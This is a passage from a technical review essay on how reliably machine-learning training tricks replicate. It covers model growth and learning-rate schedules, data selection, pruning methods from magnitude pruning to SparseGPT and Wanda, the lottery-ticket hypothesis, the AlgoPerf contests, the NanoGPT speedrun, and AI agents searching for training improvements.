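
Bu also trained an ordinary model on a complete schedule as long as the grown model's final phase. The grown model still had a significantly lower loss, so its lead did not come only from comparing it with a baseline run that was too long.

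The timing of the growth matters because the new layers need a high learning rate to catch up. Bu's grown language models caught up under WSD if the growth came by about 80 percent of the way through training, but under a cosine schedule they failed to catch up if it came at around 50 percent or later. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) similarly found that a lower learning rate after stacking hurt a 0.1-billion-parameter model.

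This dependence on WSD is a drawback if another schedule would make the ordinary model better. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), a steady decay to zero did about 0.84 percent better than the best WSD run at 80 tokens per parameter. This exceeds the 0.2 percent gap at 7 billion parameters, so Bu's saving might shrink against an ordinary model trained with that schedule.

The two studies also disagree about how to grow a model. Du and colleagues found that starting from a single layer did worse than ordinary training, and that adding randomly initialized layers was the worst way they tried to increase depth. Bu recommends starting with one layer or none and reports that randomly initialized new layers work well. Differences in schedule and optimizer may explain the disagreement, but someone needs to test both methods in the same codebase before anyone relies on a fourfold saving.

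### Data selection before and during training

More recent gains from data selection come from methods that avoid most of the repeated computation RHO loss requires. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) selects text before training, in some experiments keeping the best tenth of a large pool. Across 15 benchmarks, it scored on average 3.1 points higher than random selection and over 2 points higher than the strongest earlier method. Kaddour and colleagues excluded this type of selection, so their negative result doesn't contradict these gains.

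Gains from ordering the training data depend on the learning-rate schedule. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that saving the best text for last has brought limited gains because the learning rate is already low when the model sees it. The Index team tried raising the share of carefully chosen text in the last tenth of training. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, this gave the best benchmark score of the four combinations of schedule and data tested, but with a cosine schedule it did slightly worse than leaving the data mix unchanged. Testing under only one of these schedules could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing under only the other.

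Fine-tuning can change the ranking again. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never decayed during pretraining. The lowest pretraining loss therefore doesn't always lead to the best fine-tuned model. *DAiSy* (2026), which selects data during training with a lightweight linear model, reports gains that survived instruction tuning (fine-tuning on written requests and answers). Each of its settings was run with only one seed, so the smaller differences between them may be noise.

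## Pruning methods compared with removing the smallest weights

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually so that the finished model needs less storage and computation. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90 percent sparsity keeps a tenth of its weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to choose which weights to remove. The standard baseline is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. This baseline is hard to beat if the network can train during or after pruning, but it does badly on large language models that get no further training.

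### Pruning step by step

In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all the methods in 81 papers were versions of one procedure:

1. Train the network until it stops improving.
2. Score every weight by some estimate of its importance.
3. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero and keep them there.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy.
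5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough.

Pruning methods differ mainly in the score they use to choose what to remove. They also differ in whether they rank weights within each layer or across the whole network, and in whether they remove single weights or whole units. Unstructured pruning removes single weights, which leaves zeros scattered through each matrix that ordinary hardware can't easily exploit. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as the channels of an image network (the feature maps that a layer computes). This leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any hardware, but accuracy usually drops sooner as more is removed.

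Magnitude pruning scores a weight w by |w|. Its more complex rivals use more information.

Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss to estimate how much it would rise if a weight were removed. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) also calculates how the remaining weights should change to compensate.

Variational dropout adds random noise to every weight during training and learns how much noise each can tolerate. After training, it removes the weights with the most noise relative to their size.

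L0 regularization multiplies each weight by a random gate that can be exactly zero. Training then minimizes

loss + λ · (expected number of open gates)

so the network keeps a weight only if the weight lowers the loss by more than the penalty λ.

### An example with two weights

Suppose we must remove one weight from a neuron that computes y = 0.6·x₁ + 0.3·x₂. Over the data, x₁² averages 1, x₂² averages 16, and x₁·x₂ averages 2. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, 0.3.

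Optimal Brain Surgeon collects the three averages in a matrix H, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 16), and scores weight j by

wⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

This is the mean squared error in the neuron's output after adjusting the other weight to minimize it. The diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 1.333 and 0.083, so the scores are 0.27 for the first weight and 1.08 for the second. The method therefore removes the first weight, 0.6.

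| Weight removed | Error if the other weight stays the same | Best new value of the other weight | Error after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The smaller weight matters more because its input is about four times as large. When magnitude pruning removes it, adjusting the other weight reduces the error by a quarter, but the error is still four times as large as with the second-order choice. A real network has many more weights that could make up for a poor choice, so experiments are needed to measure how much a better score helps.

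### Magnitude pruning on translation and ImageNet

Variational dropout and L0 regularization had both achieved state-of-the-art results on small datasets. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared them with magnitude pruning on a Transformer trained to translate English into German and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran more than 4,000 experiments at sparsities from 50 to 98 percent and put no limit on tuning for any method. They first checked their code for variational dropout and L0 regularization by reproducing published results.

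Training ran for the same number of steps with every method. The version of magnitude pruning in the comparison removed weights gradually during training, and a removed weight could return if later gradients made it large enough.

| | Transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 27.29 BLEU | 76.69 percent accuracy |
| Best at low to medium sparsity | L0 regularization and variational dropout | Magnitude pruning and variational dropout, about equal |
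| Best at high sparsity | Magnitude pruning | Variational dropout |

L0 regularization did well on the Transformer but failed on ResNet-50. In hundreds of runs, it either removed no weights or reduced the model to random guessing. Gale and colleagues suspected a mismatch between training and testing. A gate that closes 10 percent of the time during training stays open in the finished model, so a network can look sparse during training but have no zero weights afterward.

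Magnitude pruning also needed less computation. The Transformer trained 1.24 times as fast with magnitude pruning as with L0 regularization, and 1.65 times as fast as with variational dropout. On ResNet-50, magnitude pruning took 12.5 hours on 8 processors, about a third of the total processor time of variational dropout, which took 9.75 hours on 32.

Variational dropout's main advantage on ResNet-50 was that it learned how many weights each layer needed. It kept more weights in the first and last layers and stayed above 70 percent accuracy with less than 4 percent of the original parameters. Magnitude pruning had removed the same fraction from every layer, which left the first layer with 188 weights at 98 percent sparsity. When Gale and colleagues left the first layer unpruned, pruned the last layer less and trained for 1.5 times as many steps, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout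 at all but the highest sparsities. At 80 percent sparsity, magnitude pruning reached 76.52 percent accuracy, 0.41 points better than a published method that used reinforcement learning to decide how much to prune from each layer.

This last round favored magnitude pruning because variational dropout did not get the extra training steps. The unpruned baseline didn't get them either, so removing 80 percent of the weights may reduce accuracy by more than the 0.17 points measured here. Even with the longer training, though, magnitude pruning used about half the processor time of variational dropout. The results justify using magnitude pruning by default on these two tasks, except perhaps when a model has to be extremely sparse.

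### Eighty-one papers with little in common

Two well-studied tasks aren't enough to rank dozens of methods, and the rest of the literature helps little. The 81 papers that Blalock and colleagues surveyed used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, in 195 combinations. Only 22 papers used the most common combination, ImageNet with VGG-16 (an older image classifier). More than a quarter of the 81 papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one.

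Results were often not comparable even between papers that used the same dataset and network. Some papers used "percent pruned" to mean the share of weights removed, and others used it to mean the share left. Three papers gave the operation count of the same network, AlexNet, as 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion, so speedups calculated from different counts were hardly comparable. Reported differences between methods were often well under one percentage point, and papers almost never gave a standard deviation.

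Researchers also changed the fine-tuning when they changed the score used to rank weights. Blalock and colleagues collected published results for ResNet-50 and found that results from magnitude pruning with different training varied nearly as much as results from different pruning methods. Researchers could therefore easily mistake the benefit of a better training recipe for the benefit of a better way to choose which weights to remove.

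To remove these differences, Blalock and colleagues built a shared codebase, ShrinkBench, and pruned more than 800 networks with it. They compared magnitude scores with gradient scores (the weight multiplied by its gradient), each ranked either within layers or across the whole network, and included random pruning as a lower bound. Magnitude scores generally did better than gradient scores, and random pruning did worst. But several changes to the test could reverse a ranking:

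- **The network.** The gradient score ranked across the whole network consistently beat the magnitude score ranked within layers on a VGG network, and consistently lost to it on ResNet-56.
- **The measure of size.** On ResNet-18, ranking across the whole network gave higher accuracy for a given number of weights, but ranking within layers gave higher accuracy for a given number of operations.
- **The starting weights.** The team trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates before pruning. The two ways of ranking by magnitude tied on one copy, but ranking across the network won at high compression on the other.
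- **The random seed.** At one setting, a sixteenfold reduction by the gradient score left accuracy at 88 percent with one seed and 61 percent with another.

Many papers try to correct for different starting networks by reporting the change in accuracy instead of accuracy itself, but that didn't work here. Ranking within layers never did better than the other method on either copy of ResNet-56, yet it appeared better when its accuracy change on the second copy was compared with the other method's change on the first.

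The survey did confirm that many papers had pruned a large share of a network's weights with little or no loss of accuracy. But pruned networks rarely beat a better architecture of the same size, and pruning helped most on architectures that were inefficient to begin with.

### Training the pruned shape from scratch

If pruning works by finding the important weights, then their trained values should be worth keeping. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* by giving a pruned network new random weights and training it from the beginning. They trained it once for as many passes through the data as the large network had received, and once for longer, with up to as much computation as the large network had used. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

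| Network | Part removed | Kept weights, fine-tuned | New weights, same number of passes | New weights, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Some of the channels | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| VGG-11 | Half the channels | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 percent of single weights | 76.06 | 74.77 | 75.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 60 percent of single weights | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

For structured pruning, training the pruned network from scratch worked at least as well as keeping its trained weights. Some of these methods let the user fix the number of channels per layer in advance, so the user could have trained the small network directly. Earlier papers had reported that pruning beat direct training. Liu and colleagues suggested that those papers had tuned the directly trained networks less carefully or trained them too little.

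The result didn't extend to unstructured pruning of larger models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks retrained from new weights mostly matched those that kept their old weights if the pruning was moderate, but on ImageNet they mostly did worse. Gale and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and the Transformer. The retrained networks always did worse, even with twice as many training steps, and the gap grew with sparsity.

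Later work also disputed the result for structured pruning. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned their ImageNet models for 20 passes at the lowest learning rate from the original training. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reported that fine-tuning for 90 passes, with a suitable, decaying learning rate, made the pruned networks better than those trained from scratch. So Liu and colleagues may also have relied on a weak baseline. The longer fine-tuning comes on top of training the large network, though. Pruning may therefore be worthwhile if a trained large network is already available. Otherwise, training a small one directly is still reasonable.

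*Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) likewise attributed much of the disagreement in the field to poor hyperparameters. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found in its own runs that fine-tuning generally beat training from scratch, by a large margin on ImageNet.

Better retraining can also make a complicated pruning score unnecessary. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small constant learning rate. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) instead repeated part of the original learning-rate schedule, starting either from the final weights or from the weights at an earlier point in training. Both versions beat fine-tuning, and the resulting general-purpose method matched several state-of-the-art methods designed for particular networks.

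### How the lottery-ticket hypothesis changed

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights, and reset the rest to their random values from before training. On small image networks, the remaining subnetwork could then train to the accuracy of the full network. It did worse when given new random values. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting values were lucky, and conjectured that networks in general contain them. If someone could find these tickets before training, training would need far fewer weights.

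Other teams had trouble replicating the result on larger models. Gale and colleagues found no winning tickets in ResNet-50 or the Transformer. Liu and colleagues traced the disagreement on CIFAR-10 to the learning rate. For VGG-16 with 80 percent of its weights removed, they got the following accuracies:

| Initial learning rate | Original starting values | New random values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
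| 0.1 | 93.74 | 93.72 |

The lucky starting values help only at the lower learning rate, and the resulting networks still do worse than networks trained from random values at the higher rate. Someone who tested only the lower rate would have found a real, repeatable benefit but missed that raising the rate tenfold made it irrelevant.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) confirmed these failures and found a way around them. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, resetting the pruned subnetwork's weights to their initial values gave 73.7 percent accuracy, about the same as new random values (73.4) and 2.4 points below the full network. But the subnetwork could match the full network if its weights were reset to their values from about the fifth pass through the data, some 5 percent of the way through training. On the smaller ResNet-20 and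 VGG-16, resetting to a point 1 or 2 percent of the way through was enough.

Frankle and colleagues therefore weakened the hypothesis in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a paper from the same year that the later one replaced. They conjectured only that a network contains such a subnetwork at some point early in training, not necessarily at the start.

To explain why the starting point matters, the team trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights but with the data in different orders. They averaged the two copies in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the error rose by less than 2 points, they called the subnetwork stable. At the high sparsities they focused on, subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they were stable. Larger networks became stable only after some training, so resetting them to the start of training was too early. The correlation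 is strong, but it doesn't prove that instability causes the lower accuracy.

The new version also does not directly reduce the computation needed for training, because finding the subnetwork requires training the full network first. The procedure for ResNet-20 removed 20 percent of the remaining weights in each round and stopped at 16.8 percent of the original weights. Reaching that size took eight rounds of training (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168) before training of the final subnetwork could begin. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems.

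### Pruning before training

Several methods are meant to find a good subnetwork before training starts, which would save computation on every step. SNIP removes the weights with the smallest |w · g|, where w is the weight and g is its gradient on a sample of data. GraSP uses the curvature of the loss to keep the weights that should improve gradient flow. SynFlow uses no data and keeps weights on strong paths from the network's inputs to its outputs.

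In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared these methods with magnitude pruning before and after training. The table gives the highest sparsity (%) at which each approach still reached the full network's accuracy.

| Network | Random, before training | SynFlow, before training | SNIP, before training | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
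| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 59 | 59 | 93.1 |
| ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet | 20 | 79 | 89.3 | 96.5 |

To reach full accuracy on VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow had to keep about six times as many weights as magnitude pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, methods that pruned before training reached full accuracy only at sparsities where random pruning did too. None of these methods was best in every setting. Magnitude pruning before training, when the weights are still random, was competitive with the others and had the highest accuracy on ResNet-20.

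The team then tested whether these methods identify important weights. If a method had removed 700 of the 1,000 weights in a layer, for example, the team removed 700 at random from that layer instead. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new random values for the remaining weights also made no difference to accuracy. The scores were useful only for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, so a short list of percentages could replace them. By contrast, magnitude pruning after training lost accuracy in both tests.

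Magnitude pruning before training did well because standard initialization gives each layer's random weights a different spread, depending on the layer's size. Removing the smallest weights in the whole network therefore takes more from some layers than from others. In an experiment that gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning lost its advantage over random pruning.

In an even simpler test, the team reversed GraSP's scores and kept the weights it ranked worst, and accuracy didn't change. At extreme sparsities, shuffling improved SynFlow on two of the networks, apparently because SynFlow tended to remove whole neurons without it. None of the original papers had reported the shuffling test on a dataset larger than handwritten digits. The test needs only a few extra runs and would have shown that the proposed explanations were doubtful.

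*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation. Before training, neither shuffling nor new random values changed the distribution of each layer's remaining weights much.

The pruning methods did outperform random pruning. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning also improved when Frankle and colleagues applied them later in training, and which individual weights they removed then began to matter. The methods may therefore contain useful ideas that only work on a partly trained network.

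### One-shot pruning of large language models

All of these experiments continued training the remaining weights after removing others. Retraining a language model with 175 billion parameters is extremely expensive, so users often want to prune it in one shot without retraining. In this setting, magnitude pruning does clearly worse than other methods.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) introduced a second-order pruning method that works on models of about GPT-3's size. On OPT-175B, an openly available model of that size, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10 percent sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30 percent. SparseGPT removed 50 to 60 percent of the weights with little loss of accuracy, and the loss was smaller in larger models.

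SparseGPT treats each layer separately. It runs some sample text through the model, records the layer's inputs X, and looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ whose outputs stay close to those of the original matrix W:

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

SparseGPT uses the score and compensating change from Optimal Brain Surgeon, as in the two-weight example. An exact solution takes a lot of computation because each row of the matrix loses different weights and so needs its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right and lets only the weights further to the right compensate for each removal. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, which reduces the computation by a factor of roughly the layer's width. Pruning the largest models takes less than 4.5 hours on a single GPU.

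*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simpler method called Wanda. It multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of its input over some sample text:

score = |wⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output and leaves the others unchanged. In the two-weight example, the typical sizes of the inputs are 1 and 4, so the scores are 0.6 and 1.2, and Wanda makes the same choice as the second-order method. If the inputs are uncorrelated, H is diagonal and the second-order score becomes wⱼ² · ‖xⱼ‖², the square of Wanda's score, so both methods rank the weights in the same order.

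Input size matters so much because large language models have outlier activations, a few dimensions whose values are consistently much larger than the rest. Suppose one input is typically 50 times as large as the others. A weight of 0.01 on that input affects the output as much as a weight of 0.5 elsewhere, but magnitude pruning would remove it early. If all the inputs were about the same size, |w| and Wanda's score would rank the weights in nearly the same order, and magnitude pruning would lose little. SparseGPT also allows for outliers, because it chooses which weights to remove from 128 columns at a time, so a column with a sensitive input can keep more of its weights than average.

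Outliers probably explain most of magnitude pruning's failure, but SparseGPT also benefits from adjusting the remaining weights. Wanda doesn't adjust them and still performs about as well, which suggests that choosing the right weights to remove matters more than compensating for their loss.

Recent papers repeat this ranking. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as effective on smaller networks but poor on large ones. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes Wanda as significantly better than magnitude pruning and competitive with SparseGPT. Both summarize earlier results, so they add little independent evidence.

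The one-shot results don't show whether retraining would close the gap. Experience with image networks suggests that retraining would at least narrow it, since the remaining weights can adjust to make up for a poor choice of which weights to remove. But magnitude pruning beyond 30 percent sparsity damages a large language model so badly that recovery might take a lot of training, and a model pruned with Wanda or SparseGPT would also improve with that training. One test would be to prune the same model to 50 percent sparsity with each method, train all the versions on equal amounts of text with separately tuned learning rates, and compare their losses throughout training. If the losses became equal after a small fraction of the original training, the choice of pruning score would matter only to users who can't retrain.

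The one-shot results also show that second-order pruning can be useful. Its central formula dates from 1993, but when networks could be retrained, magnitude pruning usually worked well enough without the extra mathematics. Thirty years later, the formula became useful because models had grown so large that retraining them took too much compute. A trick that adds nothing for one generation of models can therefore help a later one, even if the earlier negative results were correct.

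## Speed contests and automated search as tests of new tricks

In most of the comparisons described so far, researchers tuned methods that other people had invented, so a method might have done badly because they tuned it badly. In a speed contest, the people who want a method to win tune it themselves. The organizers fix the task, the target result and the hardware, and measure how long each entry takes to reach the target. When each new entry has to beat the fastest earlier one, entrants can't benefit from a weak baseline, because the previous record holder also had good reason to tune.

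This protection is weakest at the start of a contest, when nobody has tuned the first baseline much. Entrants can also fit a method so closely to one target, seed or machine that it wins the contest but is of little use elsewhere.

### AlgoPerf's two tuning rules

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress on training algorithms had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare them, and introduced AlgoPerf to provide one. The first AlgoPerf competition, whose results appear in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, had eight tasks: click prediction, MRI reconstruction, image classification with two kinds of model, speech recognition with two models, molecular property prediction, and translation. Entrants could change the update rule, the batch size and the selection of training examples, but not the model.

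Entrants chose between two tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supplied a search range or a list of five settings, the organizers tried five settings on each task, and the fastest run counted. Under self-tuning, nobody could choose settings for a particular task, and any time an entry spent tuning itself counted as training time. The organizers repeated everything with five seeds and used the median time. They used NAdamW as the baseline under both rules, tuning it separately for each.

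| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Entries besides the baseline | 10 | 5 |
| Entries that scored above the baseline | 5 | 1 |
| Winner | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
| Winner's average saving in time over the baseline | 28% | 8% |
| The same saving as a speedup | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Results that missed the target, baseline included | 33 of 154 | 31 of 84 |

The paper reports 18 submissions, but its results list only these 15 and the two baselines. Distributed Shampoo is a version of the matrix-based optimizer Shampoo that runs on many processors. Schedule-Free AdamW does not decay the learning rate, and it evaluates a running average of the weights. The other four self-tuning entries took 1.9 to 3.9 times as long as the baseline.

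Distributed Shampoo's speedup of 1.39 is close to the 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues at New York University found for matrix-based methods on language models, although AlgoPerf also counts the extra time each step takes. The 1.39 figure is rough because the calculation treats a missed target as if the entry had reached it at the deadline, which favors unreliable methods. Eight of the ten external-tuning entries beat the baseline by average time, compared with five by the official score, which penalizes missed targets more heavily. CASPR Adaptive came third in average speedup even though it had valid results on only four of the eight tasks.

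No entry reached every target. The winners succeeded mainly by training reliably on most tasks, and Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight.

### AdamW under another name

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports the results of a 2026 round under the self-tuning rule, which added a language model as a ninth task. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. Only three of the 12 other entries scored above the old NAdamW baseline, and two of those were versions of Schedule-Free AdamW.

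The third was an AdEMAMix entry whose settings phased in the slow average of past gradients over 500,000 steps, far longer than any of the runs. It therefore made little use of that average, behaved like a well-tuned AdamW, and came second. Another AdEMAMix entry that did use the slow average came 12th. Of the six methods other than NAdamW among the 12 entries, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline while working as designed.

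Muon came sixth, but a separate experiment suggests that this was partly because of the self-tuning rule. The organizers tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers and scored each run by dividing the time budget by the time to target (estimated if the run missed it). Muon averaged much higher than NAdamW when each used its best setting for each task (1.97 versus 1.51), but slightly lower when each used the single setting that did best across all the tasks (0.93 versus 0.99).

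### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible with eight H100 GPUs. It started in May 2024 from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train. Contestants may change almost anything except the text, and each record normally builds on the code of the last one. By March 2026 they had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. In June, Wang (2026) reported a further improvement from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the original run.

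The record list in Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, covers the first 21 records. These five steps gave the largest speedups:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| ReLU², QK-Norm, some layers starting at zero, padded embeddings | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Extra skip connections, momentum warmup, a cap on output scores | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
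| Much longer sequences with faster attention code | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

Together they made training 5.0 times as fast, and all the records up to the 21st made it 15.3 times as fast. The first step included ordinary tuning of the learning rate, so part of the total gain came from fixing a weak starting point. Other steps had little to do with training tricks, such as a newer version of PyTorch that cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

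METR classified all 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, adapted techniques by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Much of the speedrun therefore consisted of testing known tricks against strong competition, and the record list is good evidence that several of them, including rotary encoding and QK-Norm, replicate. The list can't be used to calculate how often tricks replicate, because contestants don't have to report the ideas that failed.

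*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by the autumn. Many of the changes behind that drop had not appeared outside the contest.

### What the significance test checks

Contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28, so one lucky seed is not enough. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, a standard t-test would require the average of five runs to be at least 0.0034 below the target, or the average of ten runs to be at least 0.0018 below it.

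The test only checks whether the new code as a whole reaches the target. A record often combines several changes, and some of them may do nothing or slow training down. The test also doesn't correct for private attempts, so someone who tries 100 versions whose true average is exactly 3.28 has a 63 percent chance that at least one passes.

### Speedrun tricks in larger models

Jordan tested whether the gains carry over to larger models by enlarging the October 2024 version of the speedrun to 1.5 billion parameters. The enlarged model matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233 of computing time. Doing the same with Karpathy's code cost $576, 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the October 2024 code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. Much of the gain therefore survived a twelvefold increase in size, though the two comparisons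 use different measures of quality.

Some individual tricks have support from elsewhere. In the Tencent study, QK-Norm and ReLU² were among the modifications that raised accuracy at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. Developers have also trained very large models with Muon, though its speedup may be smaller at that scale.

Other tricks may help only in small models. Jordan agrees that some are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. The runs are also extremely short. The 21st record used 0.73 billion tokens, about 6 per parameter, a Chinchilla ratio of only 0.3. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* warns that such short runs may not fully show how an optimizer performs in longer ones, where SOAP, for example, can overtake Muon.

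### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy published autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent searches for tricks without supervision. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains for five minutes and checks the validation loss. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and otherwise undoes it. Fortune (2026) reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements (2.9 percent).

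The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model, where they cut the time to reach GPT-2's quality from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12-fold speedup, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. The changes helped as a group, but this result doesn't show how many of the 20 contributed.

*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List) reproduces a progress chart from another run, in which 15 of 83 experiments (18 percent) produced changes that were kept. Most of the listed changes were new values for existing settings, such as half the batch size, a longer final decay of the learning rate, or a higher learning rate for the embeddings. These are useful to anyone training that model, but they come from tuning the baseline, so counting them as newly discovered tricks is misleading.

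Some of the kept changes could also be accidents. Suppose that none of n edits has any effect, the agent tries each one once, and it keeps any edit that beats the best score so far. It keeps the first edit with probability 1/2, since either of two equivalent runs is equally likely to be better. It keeps the second with probability 1/3, because that run has to be the best of three, and so on. The expected number of kept edits is

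1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

This comes to about 4 changes kept by accident in 83 experiments and 6 in 700, compared with the 15 and 20 that the agents kept in total. The real number of accidents could be lower, because many edits do harm and are unlikely to pass, or higher, because after every real improvement the score to beat comes from a single run that may have been unlucky. Rerunning each kept change with a few new seeds would show how many were accidents and would take little compute.

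### Ten thousand runs on the optimizer track

Four of METR's 77 speedrun records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate, though they didn't differ much from recent human ones. One agent found a bug that people had missed for months, in which a setting had no effect in the compiled code. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts came before these records, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

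Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one search in much more detail. The company let two agents, Codex and Claude Code, compete on a separate track of the speedrun in which the model and data are fixed and only the optimizer and its settings can change. The goal is to reach the target in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. In two weeks the agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

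The agents were good at tuning and combining methods but poor at inventing them. In one phase, the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The record came from a later phase and relied heavily on variants of Muon that people had posted publicly during the contest.

The agents also made some of the mistakes that cause unfair comparisons in published research. They didn't always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. Prime Intellect suspects the agents dropped promising methods as a result, such as Shampoo and SOAP. The final record used SOAP for some matrices, so a failure in this kind of search is weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

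Agents also rarely tried removing components. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code test the record without each component in turn and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been doing harm. Those components had presumably looked useful when the agent added them. *Open-Endedness Bench* similarly found in its logs that agents built on many results that were not real improvements.

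Later models have gone further on the same track. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, most of which made several attempts. The best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5. That model reached 3,010 steps after a day but needed nearly nine days to reach its best result, so a short test would have missed most of its progress. These figures come from the best of several attempts, and a typical attempt may have done worse.

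The 10,000 runs don't yield a meaningful hit rate, because many of them repeated a setting with a new seed or varied one setting slightly. Hit rates are available for the following searches:

| Search | Tried | Succeeded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AlgoPerf contest, external tuning | 10 entries | 5 | 50% |
| First AlgoPerf contest, self-tuning | 5 entries | 1 | 20% |
| AlgoPerf in 2026, methods other than NAdamW | 6 methods | 1 | 17% |
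| Autoresearch, charted run | 83 edits | 15 | 18% |
| Autoresearch, two-day run | 700 edits | 20 | 3% |

An AlgoPerf entry is a finished method that its supporters thought good enough to submit, so the AlgoPerf rates should be higher than the rate for untested ideas. The autoresearch rates count small edits that passed a lenient test. The two-day run may have had a lower rate because it started from a setup that Karpathy considered already well tuned.

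### Overfitting to a target, a seed or a machine

A small change in the target can reorder a contest's rankings. When the AlgoPerf organizers made the 2026 targets 10 percent easier, the genuine AdEMAMix entry rose from 12th place to second. With targets 12 percent easier, Muon rose from sixth to first. A user willing to accept a slightly worse model could therefore reasonably prefer a method that ranked low in the official results.

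Contestants can also exploit the way a contest measures success. Prime Intellect set its record with a learning rate scheduled to decay over 3,050 steps, although the model reached the target at about 2,920. Settings chosen to reach a target early may not give the lowest loss at the end of a complete schedule. Speedrun contestants also used a compiler option that saved about 3 seconds of a 3-minute run but needed about 25 minutes of untimed compilation. Jordan banned the option after the 21st record.

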